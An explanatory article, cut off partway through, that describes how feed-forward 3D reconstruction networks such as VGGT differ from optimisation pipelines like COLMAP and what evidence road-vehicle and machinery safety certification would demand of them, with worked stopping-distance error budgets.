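# Why feed-forward 3D perception models are hard to certify for robots and automated vehicles

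## What is a feed-forward 3D perception model, and what does it replace?

A feed-forward 3D perception model, or feed-forward 3D model for short, is a neural network that turns one or more images into camera positions and 3D geometry in a single pass, without searching for a best-fitting answer. DUSt3R and VGGT are the best-known examples. Older software for this task, which researchers call structure-from-motion, uses an optimisation pipeline to search for that answer. The pipeline matches points between images, then adjusts its estimates of the cameras and the points until they agree with the images as closely as possible. COLMAP is the most popular such pipeline.

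A robot or an automated vehicle needs this geometry to plan its movements. It uses the distance to an obstacle to decide when it must brake, and free space, meaning the volume that holds no obstacle, to decide where it may drive or swing an arm. Almost all of its planning also depends on its own position, relative to a map or to where it was a second ago. A camera does not measure any of this directly, because a pixel records the direction light came from but not how far it travelled. Recovering the distance takes either a second viewpoint or prior knowledge of what things look like, and pipelines and networks differ in how much they rely on each.

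### The optimisation pipeline, step by step

The pipeline first finds features, which are small distinctive patches, such as the corner of a window frame, that an algorithm can find again in another photograph. For each patch it stores a descriptor, a list of numbers that summarises the patch's appearance. SIFT, a hand-designed method from 2004, remains the standard choice according to *Global Structure-from-Motion Meets Feedforward Reconstruction* (Pan, Schönberger and Pollefeys, 2026). COLMAP looks for 8,192 features in every image by default.

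Next, the software compares descriptors across two images and matches those that are most alike. Many of these matches are wrong. For example, a façade may have forty windows whose corners look identical, so a corner of one window can be matched to a corner of another.

Geometry catches a good share of these errors. Suppose that two cameras photograph the same point in the world. The ray from the first camera through that point, together with the centre of the second camera, spans a plane, and this plane cuts the second image in a line, the epipolar line. The point must appear somewhere on it. Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, write this epipolar constraint as

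$$x_2^\top E\,x_1 = 0, \qquad E = [t]_\times R$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the positions of the point in the two images, in coordinates that account for focal length and image centre, with a 1 appended as a third entry. $R$ and $t$ are the rotation and translation between the cameras, which together make up the relative pose. The 3×3 matrix $[t]_\times$ computes the cross product with $t$, and $E$ is the essential matrix.

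For example, suppose two cameras look straight ahead, the second half a metre to the right of the first. A point lies 5 metres ahead of the first camera, 1 metre to its right and half a metre below it. It appears at (0.2, 0.1) in the first image and at (0.1, 0.1) in the second. Because only a sideways shift separates the cameras, the constraint requires the point to appear at the same height in both images. If the matcher instead proposes a partner at (0.1, 0.13), the height is off by 30 pixels at a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and the software can discard the match. A wrong partner at (0.15, 0.1) would pass because its height is correct, and it would put the point 10 metres away instead of 5. A third image from another position usually exposes this kind of error.

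Checking matches against the constraint requires $R$ and $t$, but estimating $R$ and $t$ requires correct matches. RANSAC (random sample consensus) gets around this by trial and error. It draws a few matches at random (five are enough for cameras with known focal length), computes the relative pose that fits them, and counts how many of the remaining matches lie close to their epipolar lines. It repeats this many times, keeps the pose that fits the most matches, and discards the matches that don't fit it. If half of all matches are wrong, a draw of five contains only correct ones about once in 32 tries, so the probability of getting at least one such draw in 150 is above 99%.

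Once the relative pose is known, triangulation places each point where the rays from two or more cameras come closest to meeting. If the camera barely moved or the object is far away, the rays are almost parallel and the distance is very uncertain. The software must also bring all the cameras into one coordinate system. Incremental pipelines such as COLMAP add images one at a time, while global pipelines such as GLOMAP estimate all cameras together.

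The last stage, bundle adjustment, refines every camera and every point at once by minimising the sum of squared reprojection errors:

$$\min_{\{R_i,\,t_i\},\,\{X_k\}} \;\sum_{(i,k)\in\mathcal{O}} \big\| x_{ik} - \pi_i\!\left(R_i X_k + t_i\right) \big\|^2$$

The index $i$ runs over images and $k$ over 3D points, and the set $\mathcal{O}$ contains each pair for which image $i$ shows point $k$. The feature detector found point $k$ at pixel position $x_{ik}$ in image $i$, and $X_k$ is the current estimate of the point's 3D position. $R_i$ and $t_i$ convert world coordinates into those of camera $i$, and the function $\pi_i$ projects the result onto the image using that camera's focal length and image centre. The expression between the bars is the difference between the point's detected and projected positions in the image.

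A problem with 100 images and 10,000 points has 30,600 unknowns, six for each camera and three for each point. The optimiser adjusts them in small steps until the sum of squared errors stops falling. Practical systems often replace the square with a function that grows more slowly for large errors, so that one undetected false match cannot pull the whole solution towards it. An engineer can then look up the remaining error, in pixels, for every observation.

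All this fails in some ordinary places. Pan and colleagues list the causes as textureless surfaces, too little overlap between images, camera motion that is mostly rotation, and similar-looking structures that lead the software to merge two different places into one. A warehouse with white walls and identical aisles has most of these problems.

### Why a single moving camera does not fix scale

Doubling every distance in the example above puts the cameras a metre apart and the point 10 metres ahead, but the point's image positions are still (0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1). In general, multiplying every $X_k$ and every $t_i$ by a factor $s$ multiplies the vector inside $\pi_i$ by $s$, which cancels when projection divides by depth. Images from one moving camera therefore determine the shape of a scene but not its size, so a street and a perfect tabletop model of it produce the same pictures.

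Braking depends on the missing scale factor. A machine can get it from a second camera at a measured distance from the first, from wheel sensors, from an inertial unit or from lidar. It can also estimate scale from the typical size of familiar objects such as cars, but that relies on experience rather than measurement.

### Inside the networks

DUSt3R, VGGT and similar models are transformers, the type of network that also underlies large language models. A transformer operates on tokens, which are lists of numbers that each represent a piece of the input. In VGGT, each piece is a square of 14 by 14 pixels, so an image of 336 by 518 pixels becomes 888 tokens. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates every token.

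Information moves between tokens by attention. Elflein, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VGG-T³*, give the formula:

$$o_i = \sum_j \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right) v_j$$

The layer multiplies each token by three learned matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, which are vectors of length $d$. The dot product of query $i$ and key $j$ is a score for how much token $j$ should contribute to the update of token $i$. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output $o_i$ is the weighted average of the values. An attention head is one such computation with its own matrices. VGGT runs 16 heads in parallel in each layer.

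DUSt3R, the first of these models, still relied on a good deal of older methods. *Understanding multi-view transformers* (Stary, Gaubil and colleagues, 2025) describes how it handles two images. An encoder first processes each image separately. Two decoders, one for each image, then exchange information through cross-attention, in which the queries come from one image and the keys and values from the other. The network outputs two pointmaps, which give the 3D position of the surface at every pixel. Both use the first camera's coordinate system, so the second pointmap can only be right if the network has somehow accounted for the second camera's pose relative to the first. The network doesn't output this pose, so separate software recovers it from the pointmaps with RANSAC. Given more than two images, DUSt3R runs on pairs, and another optimisation step aligns the results.

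*VGGT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Oxford and Meta, does without that machinery. Its network accepts anything from one image to several hundred. It adds five tokens to those of each image, one for estimating the camera and four auxiliary ones. The tokens then pass through two alternating kinds of attention layer, 24 of each, which exchange information first within each image and then across all images. A small further network uses the final camera tokens to compute nine numbers per image: four for rotation, three for translation and two for the field of view. The image tokens are used to produce a depth map, a pointmap and features for tracking points across images. The depth map and pointmap each come with a confidence for every pixel, which the network learns to predict in the same training run as the geometry.

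VGGT has about 1.2 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training took nine days on 64 graphics processors and penalised errors in cameras, depth, pointmaps and point tracks. The penalty has no term for epipolar lines, and Wang and colleagues deliberately gave the architecture almost no built-in geometry. They set the scale by convention, dividing each training scene by the average distance of its points from the first camera, so the network learned to produce depths and other geometry in that unit rather than in metres.

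The model's outputs also overlap, because the depth map and camera together determine a pointmap. On ETH3D, a set of indoor and outdoor scenes with very precise reference geometry, points computed this way had a lower error (0.677) than those from the dedicated pointmap output (0.709), so the two sets of points differ. This discrepancy cannot arise in an optimisation pipeline, which holds one set of cameras and one set of points.

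Later models change particular parts of this design:

- MASt3R adds to DUSt3R an output of local features for matching points between images.
- π³ ("pi-cubed") drops VGGT's dependence on which image comes first.
- Depth Anything 3 predicts a depth map and a map of viewing rays from a single output stage, and it can take known camera poses as an extra input.
- VGGT-Ω adds 16 "scene tokens" per image and lets a quarter of the cross-image layers exchange information through these alone. It keeps one dense output, depth, and handles moving objects.

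The other change in VGGT-Ω is its size. The largest version has 10 billion parameters. Wang, Chen and colleagues report in *VGGT-Ω* that point error fell from 0.275 to 0.073 as they increased the training set from a few thousand sequences to about two million. To label some of these sequences, they ran COLMAP on Internet-style videos and kept only about 0.8 million sequences from 40 million videos. The classical optimiser is therefore still used, but to label training data instead of running on the robot.

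### Accuracy and speed in 2026

*Benchmarking Efficient & Effective Camera Pose Estimation Strategies for Novel View Synthesis* (Meza, Oswald and Sattler, 2026) tested both families on 25 ETH3D scenes. It measured the share of images whose camera each method placed within a given error of the reference, after aligning the whole reconstruction to it.

| Method | Within 1° and 5 cm | Within 5° and 10 cm | Mean time per scene |
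|---|---|---|---|
| VGGT | 10.80% | 44.32% | 2.12 s |
| π³ | 22.38% | 62.36% | 2.71 s |
| Depth Anything 3 | 47.22% | 78.40% | 2.45 s |
| VGGT-Ω | 55.46% | 84.63% | 1.96 s |
| COLMAP | 77.39% | 83.07% | 87.53 s |
| GLOMAP | 77.28% | 83.41% | 64.84 s |

VGGT-Ω is about 45 times faster than COLMAP. It scores slightly higher at the looser threshold but 22 percentage points lower at the strict one. That gap may not be permanent, since VGGT, in the first row, scored barely a fifth as high as VGGT-Ω. The times come from a data-centre graphics processor and 128 processor cores, which few robots carry.

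ETH3D suits the classical pipeline because its images overlap well and the lighting is steady. Feed-forward models do better when the input is sparse. On CO3Dv2, a collection of videos that circle single objects, Pan and colleagues gave each method ten images per scene and scored the relative poses from 0 to 100 for errors up to 3°. π³ scored 48.2, and GLOMAP with SIFT features scored 25.8. The VGGT paper reports a similar result on ten frames of indoor video, at a much looser tolerance. Elflein and colleagues describe feed-forward models as about as accurate as classical methods. That seems too generous as a general statement, because the comparison depends on how many images there are and how well they cover the scene.

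Pan and colleagues found that, on photographs of landmarks, the score of the optimiser GLOMAP rose from 39.6 with five images to 76.9 with the full collection, while the score of the feed-forward network π³ fell from 46.2 to 35.2. More images give an optimiser more observations to average over, but they apparently make it harder for the network to separate relevant images from irrelevant ones. A certifier therefore cannot assume that more data make the network's answer safer.

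Computation also grows with the number of images. Attention across images compares every token with every other, so doubling the images quadruples the comparisons. Elflein and colleagues timed VGGT at more than 11 minutes for 1,000 images. Their variant, which replaces the cross-image attention with a small network fitted to each scene, took 58 seconds but produced less accurate camera poses.

Feed-forward models can be a good choice when speed matters more than small differences in accuracy. *The Turning Point of 3D Plant Phenotyping* (2026) compares COLMAP, VGGT and π³ on 26 plants. COLMAP took 6.5 minutes on average, and the networks were about 250 times faster, with only a small loss of quality for π³. However, quality was measured by how closely rendered images resembled photographs, which is quite different from measuring the error in a vehicle's estimated distance to an obstacle.

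Combining the two approaches often works better than using either alone. Meza and colleagues used VGGT-Ω's poses as a starting point for ordinary feature matching and bundle adjustment. In eight of nine test scenes, this produced better rendered images than COLMAP at any setting they tried, and took less time than COLMAP at its default setting. But the hybrid still has to solve an optimisation problem at run time, so it loses some of the network's speed.

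### Where robotics and driving research uses them

Mapping is the most direct application. VGGT-SLAM and VGGT-Long cut a long video into short segments, run VGGT on each, and join the results by optimisation. SLAM, or simultaneous localisation and mapping, is the task of building a map while tracking one's own position in it. VGGT-Long is designed for sequences that cover kilometres. Elflein and colleagues point out that when a scene is processed in segments, no single computation covers all of it, and the estimate tends to drift.

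On KITTI, a dataset recorded from a car, Elflein and colleagues measured an average depth error of 7.1% for VGGT, with 96.4% of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. That tolerance is loose for traffic, because an estimate of 49 metres for an obstacle 40 metres away would still count as correct. The evaluation also rescaled each sequence to fit the reference before computing the errors, so these figures don't measure error in absolute scale, which a single camera cannot supply.

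Wang and colleagues fed scene tokens from the reconstruction network VGGT-Ω into OpenVLA-OFT, a model that converts camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. The average success rate on the LIBERO benchmark rose from 97.1% to 98.5%. The scene tokens are internal vectors, and the system doesn't have to produce a depth map or camera pose, so an engineer would have trouble finding any geometry to check.

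These are all research results on benchmarks. None concerns a safety function in a deployed vehicle or robot, and they do not show whether any such function depends on a feed-forward 3D model today.

### What "opaque" means here

Wang and colleagues published VGGT's code and parameters, so anyone can trace the multiplications that lead from a given photograph to a given depth. But an engineer can't match those calculations to individual requirements, such as "discard any match more than two pixels from its epipolar line". In an optimisation pipeline, she can find the line of code that carries out this rule, change the threshold, and test that line separately from the rest. VGGT has 48 alternating layers of the same few operations, and no step in them corresponds to this rule or to any other sentence in a specification. Stary and colleagues write that the black-box nature of DUSt3R and similar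 models complicates their use in safety-critical applications.

Many current pipelines also use learned features and learned matchers, which are no easier to interpret than VGGT. But RANSAC and bundle adjustment still test the resulting matches, and a bad match has to get past them before it can affect the map. When VGGT runs by itself, no later step checks or corrects its output.

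## What must be shown before a perception component may be relied on for safety?

Certifying a vehicle or machine means accepting, based on evidence, that it is safe enough for a stated use. Depending on the country and the product, the certifier may be a government authority, an independent testing body, or the manufacturer itself. The certifier almost always judges the whole vehicle or machine, of which a feed-forward 3D model is one component. The manufacturer has to show that the model's errors are small and rare enough for everything that depends on it.

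### Who decides for road vehicles

In the European Union and Japan, a car needs type approval. An authority examines the design, the manufacturer's documents and sample vehicles, and its approval covers every vehicle of that type. Many of the technical rules come from the United Nations, under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals. The EU adopts these rules either as requirements or as alternatives to its own legislation (European Commission, 2025).

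The most relevant of them is Regulation 185, on automated driving systems, which a UN forum approved in June 2026. These systems do all of the driving within an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and speeds the manufacturer designed them for. The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) predicted that it would enter into force within about a month, but member countries have six months to object, counted from 30 July 2026, when the United Nations (2026) notified them. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

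Under these rules, the manufacturer must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), written shortly before adoption, describes the procedure. The manufacturer runs a safety management system and writes a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. The approval authority reviews the safety case instead of applying a fixed set of tests, and audits whether the manufacturer's test scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions.

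GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises draft guidance that requires manufacturers to explain how they apply the human benchmark but recommends no single approach. An assessor therefore has no fixed limit against which to check the error of a distance estimate.

The rules also have gaps. British officials have listed places in Regulation 185 where a requirement has no matching assessment provision, or the reverse. Japan wants a discussion of end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to driving decisions, because they are black boxes, which makes it hard to reproduce a failure or find its cause. GlobalAutoRegs lists both the British and Japanese papers and gives January 2029 as the deadline for the working group's draft amendments. Japan's concern also applies to feed-forward 3D models, although they do only part of the driving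 task.

UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers driver assistance that steers and controls speed while a human supervises. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports that manufacturers show compliance through certification and scenario-based testing, with particular attention to driver monitoring and the transfer of control. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, the driver remains responsible, and the driver's involvement is supposed to make up for some of the system's limits. The same text warns that a better system tempts the driver to supervise less. A perception model can therefore be used in a car under this regulation with weaker evidence than a driverless car would need, because the driver is assumed to be watching the road.

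In the United States, no federal authority approves a car before sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and the road-safety agency NHTSA can test cars afterwards, investigate defects and order recalls. Inside Global Tech found no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in force in May 2026. The US belongs to a second UN agreement, from 1998, under which the forum adopted a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26. This text is a template that has no legal force in a country until that country writes it into its own law.

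NHTSA (2026) asked for public comment on the draft and on how it could relate to future U.S. action. Since July 2026 the agency has also been collecting comments for voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases. For now, a company can sell a car that brakes based on the output of a feed-forward 3D model without first showing a federal official why that is safe. Some states ask for more. California, for example, requires permits for driverless vehicles.

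### From a hazard to a requirement

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 50 km/h, which is 13.9 m/s. It takes 0.5 s to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². With speed $v$, reaction time $t_r$ and deceleration $a$, its stopping distance is

$$D = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a} \approx 6.9 + 16.1 = 23.0\ \text{m}$$

The model places an obstacle at 25 m when it is really 22 m away. The car needs 23 m to stop, so the planning software calculates that it has 2 m to spare. Even if the car reacts at once, it is a metre short and hits the obstacle at about 13 km/h. If the software waits until the spare 2 m is used up, and the error stays at 3 m, the car starts to react 20 m from the obstacle and hits it at about 22 km/h.

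There is a simple formula for the second case. Call the overestimate $e$. A car that starts to react when the *reported* distance equals its stopping distance reaches the obstacle at a speed of

$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{2\,a\,e}$$

The impact speed does not depend on the initial speed, as long as $e$ is smaller than the braking distance. An overestimate of 0.5 m gives an impact at 9 km/h, and one of 3 m gives the 22 km/h above.

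Designers can prevent this with a margin $m$. The car now reacts when the reported distance falls to $D + m$. The true distance at that moment is $D + m - e$, so the car stops in time if $e \le m$. Say the designers choose 2 m. They can't spend all of it on perception, because a slight loss of grip, from 6 to 5.65 m/s², already lengthens the stopping distance by a metre. That leaves 1 m for the model:

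*When an obstacle in the car's path is about 24 m away, the reported distance to its nearest surface must not exceed the true distance by more than 1 m.*

One metre is 4.2% of a 24 m stopping distance, but only 1.3% of the 78 m needed to stop from 100 km/h. VGGT's average depth error on KITTI was 7.1%, even after rescaling. That average covers all pixels and errors in both directions, so it doesn't prove that VGGT would miss this requirement, but it does suggest that the requirement is demanding.

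Errors outside the network also use up part of the one-metre allowance. A single moving camera can't determine scale on its own, so the car might take the scale from its wheel sensors. If the tyres are 2% smaller than the software assumes, the car overestimates how far it has travelled and every distance comes out 2% too long. At 24 m, that error is about half a metre, or half the allowance. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) uses wheel diameter as an example of a quantity that is very uncertain just after the car starts and becomes better known as it drives. The camera also sits perhaps 2 m behind the front bumper, and failing to subtract that distance would use up the whole allowance.

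The manufacturer also has to state how often a violation of the requirement is acceptable. Werling and colleagues, whose paper describes the safety framework behind BMW's first system that lets the driver look away from the road, discuss a similar rule, which requires the system to detect a pedestrian within 50 m with an error of at most 1 m along the road. They write that no current perception system meets such a rule every time, and that thorough testing will always find violations.

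Assume, for illustration, that the manufacturer tolerates one collision of this kind in ten million hours of driving, and that a car has to brake hard for an obstacle once every ten hours. That makes a million encounters in ten million hours, of which only one can be allowed to end in a collision. If nothing else in the car would catch the mistake, the model may break the 1 m limit in at most one encounter in a million.

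This rate is per encounter, and it can't easily be calculated from error rates per image. As the car approaches the obstacle from 50 m to 24 m, a camera running at ten images per second takes about 19 pictures of it. An error in one picture does little harm if the other 18 are right, but fog or a wrong scale would probably cause errors in all 19.

Average depth error is also a poor guide because a distant pedestrian fills so little of the image. For an image of 336 by 518 pixels, a model estimates 174,048 distances, one per pixel. With a 60° field of view, a pedestrian 24 m away covers about 300 of those pixels, or 0.17%. The model could therefore be accurate on more than 99.8% of the image and still place the pedestrian 3 m too far away.

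Underestimates need their own limit because they make the car brake too early or for no reason, and another car may hit it from behind.

### Which standard covers which cause

Several car industry standards cover different causes of such an error. They are voluntary, but manufacturers build their safety cases on them.

ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a memory error that corrupts some of the network's parameters and makes its distance estimate 3 m too long. Engineers rate the resulting hazard by severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (whether a driver could still avert the harm). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table that turns these ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D. A possibly fatal collision in a common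 situation gets ASIL D, the strictest level, if nobody can control it, and ASIL C if a driver could normally prevent it. Hazards below A get the label QM, for quality management, and need no special safety measures under this standard.

ISO 26262 assumes that the specified function is safe. Werling and colleagues point out that if the specification doesn't require a car to slow down for bad road surfaces, driving into a pothole at full speed is not a malfunction. They see a bigger problem in the rule that engineers must resolve every error they identify. Engineers can do this for a wiring fault, but a perception system will always have some errors left.

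ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. For example, a wet road reflects the low sun, the network mistakes the reflection for road surface, and the same 3 m error appears on hardware that is working correctly. The standard's term for such a circumstance is a triggering condition. It classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes the standard's goal as reducing the risk from known and unknown hazardous scenarios.

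*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) lists five steps. Engineers identify triggering conditions (clause 7), reduce the remaining risk (clause 8) and plan the verification (clause 9). They then test the known scenarios (clause 10) and search for unknown ones, for instance with randomised simulation (clause 11).

A function with a low rating under ISO 26262 may still need additional safety measures under ISO 21448. Abbaspour and colleagues analyse a hands-free motorway function that switches on where it shouldn't because the perception system has misjudged the road. They rate the function only QM for faults, since the driver remains responsible. Under ISO 21448, however, they find the same event potentially severe and call for additional measures. A supplier who excludes QM components from scrutiny would miss this hazard.

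ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers problems that arise inside the AI. For example, the network may place low flatbed trailers too far away because few of them appear in its training data. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains that the trained model falls under ISO/PAS 8800, while ordinary code around it stays under ISO 26262, even if that code belongs to the same AI system. In a car with a feed-forward 3D model, the code that corrects lens distortion and the code that picks the nearest obstacle out of the pointmap would both remain under ISO 26262.

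### What ISO/PAS 8800 leaves open

Werling and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 starts too late. It assumes that somebody has already used the two older standards to derive error rates for the AI component from the acceptable risk for the vehicle. But ISO 21448 is vague about how to do this for cars without a supervising driver, and ISO 26262 has no good way to handle a component with some unavoidable rate of error. The one-in-a-million figure above, for example, depends on a tolerated collision rate, on how often cars must brake hard and on the assumption that nothing else catches the error, and no standard supplies these inputs.

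Hodge and colleagues complain that ISO/PAS 8800 states what a manufacturer must achieve but leaves open how to verify or measure it. An assessor may therefore know that a depth network must generalise well without knowing which test would show that it does.

Both groups offer their own methods as a remedy, so they have some interest in finding gaps. A document that prescribed particular tests would also become outdated quickly, since VGGT-Ω followed VGGT within about a year. The first objection seems more serious, because engineers can propose their own test methods if none are given, but they can't tell whether the model has passed without a target for the component.

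### The safety case and UL 4600

A safety case combines all of this into one argument. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual structure as claims, arguments and evidence. The top claim is about the whole vehicle, such as "the car does not collide with obstacles in its path more often than the agreed rate". An argument divides this claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them directly. Here, one of the smaller claims would be that the reported distance stays within the 1 m limit in all but one encounter in a million, supported by test results.

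A newer version of the method, Assurance 2.0, adds defeaters, which are reasons why the argument might be wrong. The manufacturer must either refute each defeater or openly accept the remaining risk. For example, the test distances may come from the same lidar that supplied the training distances. If that lidar overestimates distances by 2%, the network has learned the error, and the test can't reveal it. The manufacturer could answer by checking a sample of the distances with a surveying instrument.

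Chen and colleagues also report that teams sometimes draw the diagrams of a safety case to document decisions they have already made. The safety case may then look complete even though it never influenced the design.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, especially driverless vehicles. It contains long lists of topics that a safety case must address, including machine learning, maintenance and what happens after an incident, and it calls for independent assessment. It sets no pass mark for performance. For example, it can help a manufacturer notice that its safety case overlooks lens dirt, but it doesn't specify how much range error from lens dirt is acceptable.

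### Robots and other machinery

Robot arms and driverless warehouse trucks fall under machinery law. In the EU, the manufacturer must show that the machine meets the legal health and safety requirements, a process called conformity assessment, before applying the CE mark. Manufacturers assess most machines themselves, but a short list of riskier products requires a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess them.

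The technical standards, including ISO 26262, derive from IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics. IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels. Its 2010 edition lists artificial intelligence in a table of software techniques, as a way to correct faults, and recommends against it at every level except the lowest.

Machine builders more often use ISO 13849. It grades the safety functions of a control system from performance level a to e, according to how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. Level d, common for robots, allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. Engineers calculate this rate mainly from the failure rates of hardware parts, the use of duplicate channels and the share of faults that self-tests detect. The calculation doesn't count errors that a network makes on healthy hardware,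 such as reporting a person 30 cm too far away, so a camera system's calculated failure rate could meet the level d limit even though its distances are wrong.

ISO 10218 applies these ideas to industrial robots. Its 2025 edition states the required performance of individual safety functions more explicitly than the 2011 edition did. It also absorbs an earlier specification for robots that share their space with people, which gives a formula for the distance at which the robot must begin to stop:

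$$S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

$S_h$ is how far the person walks before the robot has stopped. $S_r$ and $S_s$ are how far the robot moves while reacting and while braking. $C$ allows for a hand or arm that reaches in before the sensor detects it. $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ are the uncertainties in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

If a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot that moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and stops in another 0.4 s, the first three terms are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2 m. A feed-forward 3D model that measures the person's position to within 30 cm adds 0.3 m to $S$. The standard therefore includes perception error, but the manufacturer must be able to justify the value it enters.

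The EU Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. It requires a notified body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". It is debatable whether this includes a network whose parameters no longer change after delivery. A robot maker that reads the requirement narrowly could do its own assessment of a frozen feed-forward 3D model, at least where recognised standards cover the machine.

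The same phrase affects how the EU AI Act applies. In the Act's original 2024 text, AI in machinery counts as high-risk if it is a safety component and the machine needs third-party assessment. High-risk systems must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. These requirements don't apply directly to cars, which are on a separate list, but the EU must take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Machine builders should check the amended text, since it may also have changed how the Act and the Machinery Regulation fit together.

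| Instrument | Road vehicles | Robots and machinery | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving | No | In force from the end of January 2027, unless over a fifth of members object |
| UN Regulation 171 | Driver assistance | No | In force since 2024 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Only machinery mounted on vehicles | Yes | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Only through future vehicle rules | Some safety components (2024 text) | Postponed to August 2028 for AI in products |

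Some machines, such as urban shuttles and delivery robots, fit neither column well. According to GlobalAutoRegs, UN expert groups regard them as candidates for a vehicle category of their own.

### The evidence an assessor would ask for

For the car, an assessor would probably begin with traceability. She would trace the 1 m limit from the collision hazard to the part of the system that enforces it, and from there to a test. With a feed-forward 3D model, she can trace it only as far as the network as a whole, because no layer inside is specifically designed to limit range error. The manufacturer can still link the requirement to training data, the training procedure and test results. Werling and colleagues observe that this shifts the focus of safety work from the implementation to data and tools.

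The data must then cover the operational design domain. The assessor needs to know how many obstacles the test set contains at around 24 m, of what kinds and in what light, and how accurate the reference distances are. The total number of kilometres or images doesn't provide this information. Reference distances that are off by half a metre can't be used to confirm a limit of 1 m.

She would also ask how the training data was produced. Wang and colleagues labelled part of VGGT-Ω's training set with COLMAP, so scenes where COLMAP fails are probably rare in that part of the data. Even good data can go out of date, so Skoglund and colleagues want manufacturers to keep checking, once the system is in service, that the conditions assumed in training still hold.

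The assessor would next need a list of known triggering conditions, with the measured range error under each. Candidates for a camera-based model include reflections, low sun, lens dirt and obstacles close in colour to the road. The list should also include the number of input images, since extra images made π³ less accurate. The assessor would also want to see how the engineers searched for conditions they had not thought of, and how many new ones they found in the latest round. If they still find several in each round, it is too early to stop searching.

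The residual error rate should be stated per encounter with an obstacle, with a confidence interval. A single overall rate is not enough, because a model that meets the limit in daylight could fail far too often at dusk. Hodge and colleagues warn that average scores on a fixed dataset hide such local failures. The manufacturer also has to justify the target. Abbaspour and colleagues list several accepted principles, including that the new system must be at least as good as what it replaces and that it must prevent more harm than it adds. These principles can lead to different targets for the same car.

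Evidence from operation comes after approval. UN Regulation 185 requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles, report on their safety and store relevant data. GlobalAutoRegs summarises European Commission work on warning signs that could appear before anyone is hurt. On a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

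If a car monitors near misses using distances from the same feed-forward 3D model it drives with, the monitoring can miss the model's errors. An overestimate of 3 m makes a near miss look like a comfortable gap, so no problem is recorded. The assessor should therefore ask for a second source of distance, such as radar, on at least part of the fleet.

The last item is control of changes. The safety case needs a rule for which tests the manufacturer repeats after retraining the network, changing a camera or extending the operational design domain. In an optimisation pipeline, an engineer can often repeat only the tests that a change affects. Retraining a network, however, can alter all of its parameters at once. The new version may have a lower average error and still do worse on pedestrians at 24 m, so the old test results no longer count as evidence for it.

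Regulators haven't agreed on how closely to supervise such updates. The Netherlands has proposed that authorities audit a manufacturer's management system for AI, including its change control, instead of re-approving each model update. This would be practical for companies that retrain often, but only the manufacturer would be checking whether a new version breaks the 1 m limit.

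## What evidence did the optimisation pipeline give that the network does not?

An optimisation pipeline can also report an obstacle at 25 m when it is really 22 m away. But along with the distance, it produces several other numbers that help an engineer judge how much to trust that distance. For some camera arrangements, the engineer can calculate the expected error before the car is built.

### Residuals and inlier counts

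A residual is the difference between a measurement and the value the finished estimate predicts for it. In bundle adjustment, the residuals are the reprojection errors, and an engineer can check them for patterns. If they grow towards the image corners, the lens calibration is probably off. If one camera out of six has much larger residuals than the others, something may have knocked it out of place. Bratulić and colleagues, using a quick approximation to the reprojection error, put the usual error of a well-calibrated system below 1 to 2 pixels.

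The inlier count is the number of matches that agree with the pose RANSAC has chosen. If 400 out of 500 matches agree, the pose is probably right, whereas 12 out of 500 could be a coincidence.

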